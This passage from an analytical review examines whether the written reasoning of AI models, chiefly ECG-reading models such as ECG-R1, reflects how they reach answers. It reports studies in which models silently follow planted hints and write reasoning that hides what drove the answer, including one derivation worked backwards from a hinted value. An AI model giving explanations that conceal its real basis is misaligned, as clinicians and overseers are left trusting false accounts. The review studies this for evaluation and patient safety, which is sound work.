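| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers depended heavily on its trace for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. This dependence also had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. On the logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one point, although cutting or corrupting it changed many answers. A trace can change many answers with little effect on accuracy if it corrects about as many as it makes wrong. So the small accuracy differences in the training comparisons, such as CardioThink's 0.87 points, can't show whether an ECG model's answers depend on its written reasoning.

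On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its trace when it can already answer without one. If so, ECG-R1 might rely less on its trace too, since it usually names the right diagnosis before it is asked any questions about evidence. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for ECGs.

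None of these tests is conclusive. Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of how the model reached its answers, and they intended each test to rule out only one way a trace could be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues point out two further problems. First, a model may have several routes to the same answer. For example, it could both recall the square root of 144 and calculate it, so deleting the written calculation might not change the answer even if the calculation normally contributes. Second, an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so its answer could change simply because the text is strange.

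### Planting a hint

Another method changes the question instead of the trace. Researchers add a cue that points to a particular answer, such as "the answer is C". When the model switches to that answer, they check whether the trace mentions the cue.

Anthropic tested two reasoning models this way in 2025. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite another team's result of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, so the rate evidently depends on the hints and set-up as well as the model.

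In one case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that used the value 0.8 to reach 4. Researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that it had worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8. Someone reading the derivation would have taken it for ordinary forward reasoning.

Moll, Graf and colleagues (2025) applied the method to chest X-rays in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, using a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image as cues. Text cues changed the models' explanations more than image cues did, and accurate answers did not reliably come with good explanations. Radiologists validated the scoring, which is uncommon in studies of this kind. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) summarise the study in *Position, Not Provenance*.

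A model can also mention a cue without resisting it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested this on non-medical pictures, including scenes of coloured polygons. They took 50 scenes on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the right colour without a cue.

| Cue pointing to a wrong colour | Followed the cue | Followed it without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
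| Marks on the image and a written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

With the written hint added, the model disclosed far more and was wrong slightly more often. Of the 49 explanations that led to the wrong colour, 35 were incomplete, mentioning the written hint but not the marks.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues then told the model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues before answering. On 40 matched scenes, silent errors fell from six to zero, but the model still followed the cue on 39 scenes. Disclosure and errors both increased in three of the four models tested on polygons.

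Newer commercial models vary just as much. On a set of picture comparisons, GPT-6 Luna followed the misleading cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. On recoloured photographs, it followed them in none of 48 cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time. These samples are small, but they show that a model that openly mentions a suggestion has not necessarily judged it on its merits.

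### Passing on a hint without mentioning it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithfulness. A model's computation involves many things at once, and a short text has to leave most of them out. The answer could therefore depend on the trace even if the trace omits the hint.

They tested this on text-only models with three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, the answer hidden in metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the traces from three small models were unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then separated the hint's effect into two parts by swapping traces between the versions of the question with and without the hint:

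direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, original trace) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, trace written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original trace)

Suppose a model gives "prolonged QT" a probability of 10% for an ECG. Someone prints "prolonged QT" in the margin but keeps the model's original reasoning, and the probability rises to 25%. The note's direct effect is 15 percentage points. They then remove the note and supply the reasoning that the model wrote while the note was there, and the probability rises from the original 10% to 50%. The note's indirect effect is 40 points. That reasoning might never mention the note, but the note could still affect the answer by leading the model to report falsely that the T wave ends late.

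With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. With the metadata hint, which gave the answer away, the direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect.

They also replaced the supposedly unfaithful traces with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the traces must have mattered in those cases. But these figures also mean that in most cases the answer stayed the same without the trace.

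Another of Zaman and Srivastava's experiments supports their argument less well. They sampled 16 traces for each question, and a small Gemma model mentioned the professor in at least one trace for about 90% of questions. They take this as evidence that single traces are incomplete, not unfaithful. But the other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped with the other hints. Someone using a medical model normally gets one reading, so it doesn't help them if a different attempt would have mentioned the hint.

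Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace can leave out a hint and still affect the answer, as the trace in the invented example did. That trace would still mislead a clinician about why the model reported a long QT interval, though the clinician could find the mistake by measuring the interval. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

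### Editing one clinical detail

Bhowal and Mahanta applied Lanham and colleagues' direct approach to medical images. They tested LLaVA-Med, a seven-billion-parameter medical model, and the four-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. Each model answered 1,000 questions from VQA-RAD, a set of questions written by clinicians about X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The main results come from roughly 500 questions per model that had a fixed set of possible answers. Nearly all of these were yes-or-no questions.

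Each model wrote its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side, size, severity or presence of a finding, and stated the answer that the new text implied. For example, changing "the heart appears enlarged" to "the heart appears normal in size" changes the implied answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" from yes to no. Bhowal and Mahanta then gave the tested model the edited text with the original image and recorded how often it gave the implied answer.

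A model might give that answer because it relies on its own reasoning, or because it defers to any text it is given. Bhowal and Mahanta therefore supplied the same edited text in different ways. In some runs, they put it in the prompt as outside evidence, with or without an instruction to rely on it, or with a label naming its source. In others, they put it where the model's own reasoning would go, and the model generated only the answer.

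| How the model received the edited text | LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer (%) | MedGemma gave the implied answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence, with an instruction to rely only on it | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| As evidence, without the instruction | 34.3 | 46.9 |
| As "a senior radiologist's note" | 24.2 | 46.1 |
| As "a medical student's note" | 24.0 | 42.5 |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16.0 | 45.9 |
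| In the place of the model's own reasoning | 73.5 | 61.6 |

The last two rows show the title's contrast between provenance, where the prompt claims the text came from, and position, where the text actually appears. LLaVA-Med followed the edited text 16% of the time when the prompt called it the model's own finding, and 73.5% of the time when it was placed where the model's own reasoning goes.

The paper's title fits the results for LLaVA-Med better than those for MedGemma. In the main comparison, between the first row and the last, position raised LLaVA-Med's rate on matched questions by 39.8 points and MedGemma's by 4.9 (margin of error 0.3 to 9.3). Provenance also affected LLaVA-Med's rate, which was half as high when the text was labeled as the model's own finding as when it had no label.

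In the controls, paraphrasing the reasoning without changing any clinical facts altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical detail rather than the wording. Removing the instruction to rely on the text had no clear effect on LLaVA-Med but lowered MedGemma's rate by 9 points, so about a sixth of MedGemma's apparent reliance on the evidence came from the instruction. MedGemma also followed reasoning attributed to the senior radiologist slightly more often than reasoning attributed to the student.

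When Bhowal and Mahanta replaced the image with a plain grey one, the false statements changed MedGemma's answers 68.3% of the time, up from 55.9% with the real image. The real image had evidently prevented some of these changes. LLaVA-Med's rate rose by only 2.4 points.

### Relying on the reasoning or copying the answer

Bhowal and Mahanta's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that a high score on their test means someone reading the trace "is reading the thing that produced the answer".

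The reasoning traces averaged only 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. One LLaVA-Med trace reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence already states the answer. Getting a different answer after changing it shows that the model can copy a conclusion from one line to the next, but not that it reasons from findings.

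The results by type of edit fit this. When the edited text took the place of the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed 86% of edits to whether a finding was present, which often settle a yes-or-no question by themselves, but only 17% of edits that swapped left and right. MedGemma's rates were 74% and 47%. The left–right figures come from just 29 and 38 questions, but both models followed these edits among the least, however they received the text. Bhowal and Mahanta note that confusing the two sides can lead to treatment in the wrong place.

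The controls for deference are also incomplete. Bhowal and Mahanta varied the instruction and the source label only when they supplied the text as evidence. They never put a bare answer, or another patient's reasoning, in the position of the model's own trace. They also told the model to use only the evidence in one position and to reason only from the image in the other, so LLaVA-Med's 40-point difference may not come from position alone.

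Rahimiakbar and colleagues did test answers given without reasoning, using 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues. They inserted different text before Qwen2.5-VL's final answer and counted how many answers were right.

| Text before the final answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Reasoning the model wrote with the misleading cues | 3 |
| Reasoning it wrote without the cues | 30 |
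| Only the answer from that clean reasoning | 38 |
| The clean reasoning with its answer removed | 1 |

Replacing the misled reasoning with clean reasoning produced 27 more correct answers. Giving the model only the answer from the clean reasoning worked even better, and giving it the reasoning with the answer removed barely helped, so the gain is not strong evidence that the model uses its reasoning. Much of the remaining text only described in general terms how to approach the question, so a trace with specific visual findings might have helped more. Still, any experiment that swaps or edits a trace needs to test the answer and the reasoning separately. This includes the brain MRI experiment by Le-Duc and colleagues, because the doctors' descriptions nearly stated the diagnosis.

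An editing experiment can show that the answer depends on the trace, but not why the model wrote that trace, even if the trace is longer and doesn't state the answer. A model could reach a diagnosis from the image vectors, write findings to match, and then derive its final answer from those findings. Editing the findings would then change the answer, even though the model had reached the diagnosis before writing them.

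### Changing the QTc in an ECG reading

Bhowal and Mahanta knew of no earlier experiment that edited a medical vision-language model's own reasoning, and a limited search found none on an ECG model. Oh and colleagues gave models correct findings but didn't alter findings a model had written.

Khatibi, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) address a similar question in *CARE-ECG* with a different method. Their system compresses an ECG into numerical factors, sorts each factor into levels such as low, middle and high, and calculates the probability of each diagnosis with a network of conditional probabilities. It then searches for the smallest change in the factors that would change the diagnosis. The paper gives the example of asking whether a shorter QT interval would lower the risk of an infarction.

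The network in this system calculates the diagnosis from the factors, so the diagnosis depends on them. But a language model writes the explanation afterwards, so changing a factor tests the network, not the written reasoning. The system learns the factors by training to reconstruct the ECG, and that training does not require any single factor to represent the QT interval.

A direct test could use ECG-R1, whose fifth step covers electrolytes and the QT interval. Researchers would choose recordings with a normal QTc, confirmed by hand, on which the model writes a QTc of about 440 ms and doesn't diagnose a prolonged QT. They would change the figure to 520 ms, leave the ECG as it is, and let the model continue from the end of step five. Several details matter:

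- They have to delete step six and the final answer, because step six states the conclusion and the model could copy it.
- The rest of the trace has to agree with the new figure. At 75 beats a minute, a QTc of 440 ms corresponds to a measured QT of about 394 ms, and 520 ms corresponds to about 465 ms. If the trace gives the QT as well, they have to change both.
- The words "within normal limits" have to go, but "prolonged" shouldn't replace them. If the trace contains only the number, the model has to apply the limit itself. A second version with the word "prolonged" would show how much more often the model follows a stated verdict than a measurement.
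- They need comparison runs in which the model continues from the unedited trace, from one that gives the same value as 0.44 seconds, and from one that changes 440 ms to 430 ms. None of these should add a prolonged QT to the diagnosis.

The possible results would support different conclusions.

| Result of the edit | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "Prolonged QT" enters the answer | The answer can depend on the written QTc | Whether the original 440 ms came from the ECG, and whether the model had settled on a diagnosis before writing it |
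| The answer stays the same and step six ignores the 520 ms | The written QTc had little influence in this case | Whether the ECG outweighed it or the model ignores this step in general |
| The model writes that 520 ms doesn't fit the ECG | The model compared the text with the recording | Whether it would notice a smaller error |
| Another diagnosis appears | The trace affects the answer | Whether the inference is sound: low calcium can lengthen the QT interval, so adding it would make more sense than adding atrial fibrillation |

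An unchanged answer would be especially hard to interpret for ECG-R1, which may have learned from its training traces to leave a prolonged QTc out of the diagnosis. Repeating the test with a blank image and no signal would help. If "prolonged QT" then appeared in the answer, the real ECG had probably been overriding the text. If it still didn't appear, the model probably makes little use of the step.

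A changed answer wouldn't be entirely good news either, because the model would have based it on a false number despite an ECG that contradicts that number. In ordinary use, mistakes in the model's own reasoning would affect the diagnosis in the same way, though a clinician who found one would then have good reason to reject the diagnosis.

Trying a range of values would show more than a single jump to 520 ms. If ECG-R1 applies its protocol's limit of 440 ms, "prolonged QT" should start to appear just above 440 ms. If the phrase appears only at extreme values, the model may merely associate it with large numbers. The researchers could also record the probability of the phrase at each value, since an edit can make a diagnosis more likely without making it the model's first choice.

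One recording would prove very little, but if the answer changed in 60 of 200 recordings, the rate would be 30%, give or take about 6 points. That rate would apply only to the QTc, so the rhythm step needs its own test, such as replacing "no discernible P waves" with "a P wave before every QRS complex" in a reading of atrial fibrillation. For ischaemia, researchers could move the reported ST elevation from leads II, III and aVF to V1–V4 and see whether the answer changes from inferior to anterior infarction. This edit changes the location of a finding, like the left–right swaps that LLaVA-Med and MedGemma often failed to follow.

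The machine's printed reading on an ECG can also serve as a natural planted hint. Researchers could add "QTc 520 ms" to the header of an image whose true QTc is 440 ms. If the model then diagnosed a prolonged QT, they could check whether its reasoning trace cited the header or presented 520 ms as a measurement of the waves. Swapping the reasoning traces, as Zaman and Srivastava did, would show how much of the header's influence passed through the written steps.

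## What clinicians can do with a step-by-step reading

During a shift, clinicians can compare a model's written steps with the tracing, though they can't edit its reasoning and rerun it. The comparison is worth doing if it helps them catch wrong diagnoses and takes less time than reading the ECG from scratch. Jin and colleagues asked cardiologists to rate ECG-R1's readings, but didn't measure whether the steps helped them catch errors or saved time. The evidence on catching errors comes mostly from studies of people who used checklists or received wrong advice from a computer.

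### How cardiologists rated ECG-R1

Four licensed cardiologists from hospitals in Ma'anshan, Beijing and Hefei scored readings of 100 ECGs drawn at random from the test set. They rated each reading on seven scales from 1 to 5.

| Scale (average out of 5) | GPT-5.1 | PULSE | GEM | ECG-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical relevance | 2.80 | 3.59 | 4.16 | 4.55 |
| Analytical accuracy | 2.83 | 3.97 | 3.89 | 4.34 |
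| Analytical completeness | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.05 | 4.43 |
| Reasoning quality | 2.80 | 3.34 | 4.03 | 4.48 |
| Novelty of findings | 2.46 | 2.94 | 2.82 | 3.25 |
| Clinical value | 2.66 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 4.38 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.66 | 3.90 | 3.84 | 4.38 |

Analytical accuracy matters most here because it measures medical errors. A score of 5 means completely accurate, 4 mostly accurate and 3 some errors. PULSE scored slightly higher than GEM, and Jin and colleagues suggest this is because PULSE's short readings contain fewer mistakes. ECG-R1 scored highest even though its readings are long.

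The average score of about 4.34 doesn't show how common serious errors were. It could mean that a third of the readings were completely accurate and the rest mostly accurate, or that five in six were completely accurate and one in six had severe errors.

The seven scales also seem to overlap. Scores for clinical value and overall satisfaction are almost identical for every model, so the cardiologists may have scored their general impression of each reading. The reasoning quality scale gives top marks for a "clear and coherent reasoning structure", which favours ECG-R1's headed steps, much as the model graders' fidelity score did. Jin and colleagues don't mention hiding which model wrote each reading, and the headings would have made ECG-R1 easy to recognise anyway.

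The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.10 for PULSE's accuracy, but whole-number scores that average 3.97 must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.16. The reported figures may instead describe the spread between the four cardiologists' averages. If so, the cardiologists disagreed strongly about whether ECG-R1 found anything new, with a standard deviation of 1.78, and ECG-R1's 0.45-point lead over GEM in accuracy is smaller than the typical difference between raters. Every cardiologist could still have scored ECG-R1 higher than GEM, but the paper doesn't give their individual scores.

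Even perfectly blinded ratings wouldn't show how many errors a clinician catches. If a reading gives a false QTc, a cardiologist who trusts the number instead of measuring the interval won't lower the accuracy score. A model can therefore score well because it makes few errors or because its errors are hard to notice. Researchers can count the errors caught only if they know in advance which readings are wrong.

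### One reading, checked line by line

Jin and colleagues print ECG-R1's full reading of recording 47746237. The stored report lists sinus rhythm, ventricular bigeminy, probable enlargement of the left atrium and a prolonged QT interval. ECG-R1's final answer, "Sinus rhythm; Ventricular bigeminy", includes the first two findings but omits the other two.

The training formula for diagnosis overlap would give this answer 2 out of 4, but the paper's main accuracy measure could give it 100% because it doesn't penalise omissions.

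| Step | What ECG-R1 wrote | How to check it | Stored report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sinus rhythm at 67 beats a minute, with ventricular bigeminy | Look for an early, wide beat after each normal one | Agrees on the rhythm and the bigeminy |
| 1 | P waves upright in II, III and aVF, with no width or height | Measure the P wave in lead II and look at its end in V1 | Probable left atrial enlargement |
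| 2 | PR interval about 160 ms; normal beats narrower than 100 ms | Count four small squares for the PR interval and less than two and a half for the QRS | No conduction problem |
| 3 | Low voltage in the chest leads | Compare the height of the QRS in V1–V6 with 10 mm | No low voltage |
| 4 | No significant ST changes and no pathologic Q waves | Inspect every lead, using only the normal beats | No ischaemia or infarction |
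| 5 | Normal QTc of about 440 ms | Measure from the start of the QRS to the end of the T wave | Prolonged QT interval |

A reader could confirm every sentence about the P waves and still miss the enlarged atrium. In ECG-R1's protocol, the sign of an enlarged atrium is either a notched P wave wider than three small squares in lead II or a deep negative end to the P wave in V1. The reading mentions neither sign. ECG-R1 does sometimes include this check. Its reading of another recording, for example, describes the P wave in lead II as normal in duration and amplitude. A clinician would have to know the protocol or have a copy at hand to notice the omission here.

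The low voltage in step three has the opposite problem, because it is an abnormal finding that the conclusion never mentions. A clinician who checked it would either confirm a finding that both the stored report and ECG-R1's answer omit, or discover an error that did not visibly affect the diagnosis.

Step four takes the longest to check. Each lead on a standard printout shows about three beats at this rate, and every second beat comes from the ventricles. ST and T wave changes are expected in those beats, so the reader has only one or two useful beats per lead.

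The QTc is the most serious disagreement, since a long QT interval raises the risk of dangerous rhythms. A clinician can work backwards from ECG-R1's figure with the usual correction, called Bazett's formula:

QTc = QT ÷ √RR, with RR in seconds

At 67 beats a minute, the average RR interval is 60 ÷ 67 = 0.896 seconds, and its square root is 0.946. A normal QTc of 440 ms corresponds to a measured QT of 440 × 0.946 = 416 ms, or a little over ten small squares. If the clinician counts twelve squares instead, which is less than two millimetres more on paper, the QTc is about 507 ms. That is clearly prolonged, and the stored report is right.

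ECG-R1's QTc is also exactly at its protocol's limit of 440 ms, so a slightly higher heart rate would put it over. GEM's reading of the same recording gives a rate of 72 beats per minute. With the same QT of 416 ms, that rate raises the QTc to 456 ms.

An average rate is a poor guide in bigeminy because the intervals alternate. Suppose each early beat comes 500 ms after a normal one, and the next normal beat follows 1,290 ms later. The average rate is 67 beats a minute, but a QT of 416 ms gives a QTc of 440 ms with the average interval, 366 ms with the long one and 588 ms with the short one. The trace gives one number without specifying which interval or beats it applies to.

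The error could be in the stored report. A machine probably wrote it and may have included the ventricular beats in its QT measurement. Those beats have wide QRS complexes, which lengthen the QT interval. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) compared automatic readings of ECGs from 526 patients with a careful analysis and found that about 39% of the automatic readings were wrong.

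GEM reported "prolonged" QTc intervals in several leads, in agreement with the stored report, but the same text described lead V1 as having no QRS complexes. A clinician who rejected GEM's reading because of that obvious mistake would have lost the QT warning too. Jin and colleagues discuss GEM's errors in this case at length but mention neither its QT warning nor the two diagnoses ECG-R1 left out.

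### Do checklists help people read ECGs?

ECG-R1's protocol resembles checklists that researchers had already tested on people. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013) gave difficult ECGs to 15 cardiology fellows with 8 to 11 years of experience reading them. The checklist covered rate, rhythm, thickened or enlarged chambers, ischaemia and intervals.

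The fellows first read 12 ECGs in their usual way and made 282 errors, counting both missed and wrong diagnoses. They then rechecked six of the ECGs with the checklist and six without it. They removed 26 of 134 errors (about 19%) with the checklist and 3 of 148 without it. Rechecking took 63 seconds per ECG with the checklist and 35 without. Most readings didn't change, and four of the 89 that the fellows rechecked with the checklist got worse.

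The fellows always made the pass without the checklist first, and the two passes covered different ECGs, so practice or easier recordings could explain some of the benefit. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) removed this problem by randomising the order. Sixteen cardiology residents read 12 ECGs, then checked half with a checklist and half after a simple instruction to check their interpretation. They corrected 0.27 errors per ECG with the checklist and 0.04 without it.

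Eye tracking showed that the residents also looked at more of the ECG with the list, viewing 65% of the leads at least once, compared with 55% without it. They spent 32 seconds checking with the list and 21 without it, so the extra time may have helped as much as the list itself. Even with the list, they left more than four fifths of their errors uncorrected.

In a related experiment using a heart examination simulator, Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2013) found that a checklist improved clinicians' accuracy only when they could collect more information, not when they went through the list from memory. By analogy, clinicians who read ECG-R1's reasoning trace without going back to the ECG would be unlikely to spot a mistake, even though the trace covers the right topics.

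Other trials found no clear benefit. In *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (2019), Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues randomly assigned 61 doctors to a checklist about thinking errors, one about ECG content, or none. Neither checklist significantly improved the doctors' readings of 20 ECGs.

Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, tested 31 paediatricians on ten children's ECGs, five of which showed a condition that can cause sudden death. Paediatricians with a checklist caught 72.5% of the risky ECGs, and those without one caught 79.2%. That difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for a sample large enough to detect a 15-percentage-point difference, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

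The timing of the checklist may explain the conflict. Readers in the two successful ECG studies committed to their own interpretation before using the list to look again, while readers in the two unsuccessful ones used it during the first reading. One result from 2013 fits this explanation less well. When Sibbald and colleagues gave the fellows six new ECGs and the checklist from the start, the fellows made about 1.1 errors per ECG, down from 1.6 on the earlier recordings. But the two sets of ECGs were different, and the fellows had already practised on 12 ECGs.

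How much a checklist helps may also depend on the reader's expertise, but the evidence is mixed. Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist can't make up for limited knowledge of ECGs. Their list reminds a paediatrician to look for a long QTc, but the paediatrician still has to measure it. But in a 2014 study of clinicians with different levels of experience, Sibbald found that novices benefited disproportionately.

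Experienced readers don't normally work through a fixed sequence every time. Davies and colleagues interviewed 31 practitioners and surveyed another 31 for *How do healthcare practitioners read electrocardiograms* (2019), and found that with experience, practitioners switched between a formal method and recognising familiar patterns. Davies and colleagues suggest that a systematic approach can pick up details that pattern recognition misses. The fellows in the 2013 checklist study similarly estimated that they used a checklist-like approach for about two thirds of their ECGs. A protocol reading therefore resembles the way experts check an ECG more than the way they first recognise what's wrong with it.

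### Letting the reader supply the findings

Cairns, Bond and colleagues (2017) divided the work differently in *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation*. The reader finds the waves and answers the software's series of questions about the tracing. The software then suggests every diagnosis for which the answers meet at least half of the stored criteria.

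This is almost the reverse of relying on ECG-R1, which has to find the waves itself and leaves the reader to judge the result. It fits the results of Oh and colleagues' stepwise examination, in which models often identified the right criteria but couldn't locate the evidence, while physicians located it almost perfectly.

Readers were right 51.4% of the time with the system and 42.6% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took an average of 630 seconds per ECG with the system, compared with 109 without it. They became about 130 seconds faster with practice, but the system was still far too slow for a busy ward.

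Cairns and colleagues also report that the program suggested the right diagnosis more often than the reader did for seven of the ten ECGs. But in their counts for interpretations with one to twelve suggestions, the program's list included the right diagnosis in 53 of 139 cases, while the reader was right in 58. One reason is that the system did not collect the height of the QRS complex, so it couldn't complete the criteria for a thickened left ventricle.

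The software explicitly told readers to check for misplaced electrodes, but they got no better at detecting them. The first step of ECG-R1's readings is usually a statement that there is no lead reversal. If a direct instruction to check didn't help readers find the problem, that statement probably won't either.

### When the computer is wrong

A model's trace lists what to examine, as a checklist does, but it also supplies the answers. Those answers can make clinicians less likely to trust their own reading. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it.

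*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion (%) | Correct with a wrong suggestion (%) |
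|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown little benefit from experience. The error rate was artificially high, and the suggestion was a category with no reasoning, so the experiment shows how strongly an unexplained answer can influence a specialist, but not whether a written explanation would have helped.

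Computer readings have a similar effect on people reading ECGs. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) tested cardiology and non-cardiology fellows and found that incorrect proposals substantially reduced their accuracy. The fellows' confidence was also poorly matched to their accuracy, so clinicians can't rely on feeling unsure to know when to check the computer's reading.

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025) found that physicians changed about 30% of the automated readings of 159,630 ECGs in everyday work. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with over 36 years changed 28%. The study describes this as an increasing trend, although the most experienced group changed only slightly more than the least experienced. It counts all changes, whether or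 not they corrected an error, and a reading left unchanged may have been checked carefully or not at all.

A step-by-step reading could reduce automation bias by giving the clinician specific claims to check, such as a QTc of about 440 ms. It could also increase the bias, because a long, fluent explanation makes a wrong answer look carefully considered. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this second effect plausible but notes that the studies it identified had not tested it directly.

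The cardiologists who reviewed Cheng and colleagues' T-wave model probably approved the reasoning behind a number of wrong answers, which lends some support to this concern. But they weren't deciding whether to act on the model's advice, so their approval doesn't measure over-reliance.

None of these studies measured how many errors clinicians catch, or how much time they spend, when they use ECG-R1's written readings. Jin and colleagues only collected opinions of the readings. The checklist studies measured errors and time but used no model, and Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice given without a written explanation.

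A trial could combine these designs. Clinicians would read ECGs with either the model's label alone or the label and its full reasoning trace, and some of the labels would be wrong. The researchers would count how many wrong and how many correct labels each group rejected, and measure how long each group took. The wrong readings should include omissions as well as false statements, because omissions can easily go unnoticed, as the bigeminy recording shows.

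Such a trial wouldn't have to be very large. If clinicians rejected 40% of wrong labels shown alone and 55% of those shown with a trace, about 170 wrong readings per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If each clinician assessed ten wrong readings, each group would need 17 clinicians, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike. The researchers could also track eye movements to see whether clinicians looked at the waves named in the trace or only at the text. Eye tracking is an established method in ECG research. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (2025) covers 19 studies with up to 91 participants.

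### Choosing what to check

The fellows in the 2013 study spent about a minute rechecking each ECG with a checklist. ECG-R1's reading of the bigeminy recording contains roughly 35 separate statements, depending on how one divides them. Checking them all in a minute would leave less than two seconds for each, so a clinician has to choose which ones to check.

The checklist and automation-bias studies both suggest reading the ECG before opening the model's reasoning. The clinician then has an independent reading to compare with the model's, and any disagreement shows where to measure again. For the bigeminy recording, a clinician who had already counted twelve small squares for the QT interval would notice the problem in step five immediately, while one who started with the model's reasoning might see "within normal limits" and never count. But reading the ECG first saves no time, so a department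 that adopted the model to speed up its work would have little reason to do it.

Some steps also deserve more suspicion than others. The general-purpose models that Stelling and colleagues tested correctly classified the QRS complex as narrow or wide in 66% to 91% of their answers, but they got the QTc category right in only 39% to 68%. Always choosing the most common QTc category would have scored 69%. That study was small and didn't include ECG-R1, but ECG-R1 has the same weakness. If a clinician has time for only one measurement, the QT interval is often a good choice, unless the patient has chest pain, in which case the ST segments come first.

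Omissions need a different kind of check because no sentence in the trace points to them. The simplest is to compare the reading with the protocol and look for missing items. Software could do this reliably, for example by flagging any reading that doesn't give the width of the P wave. It could also print its own measurements next to the model's, so that the clinician sees immediately which numbers disagree.
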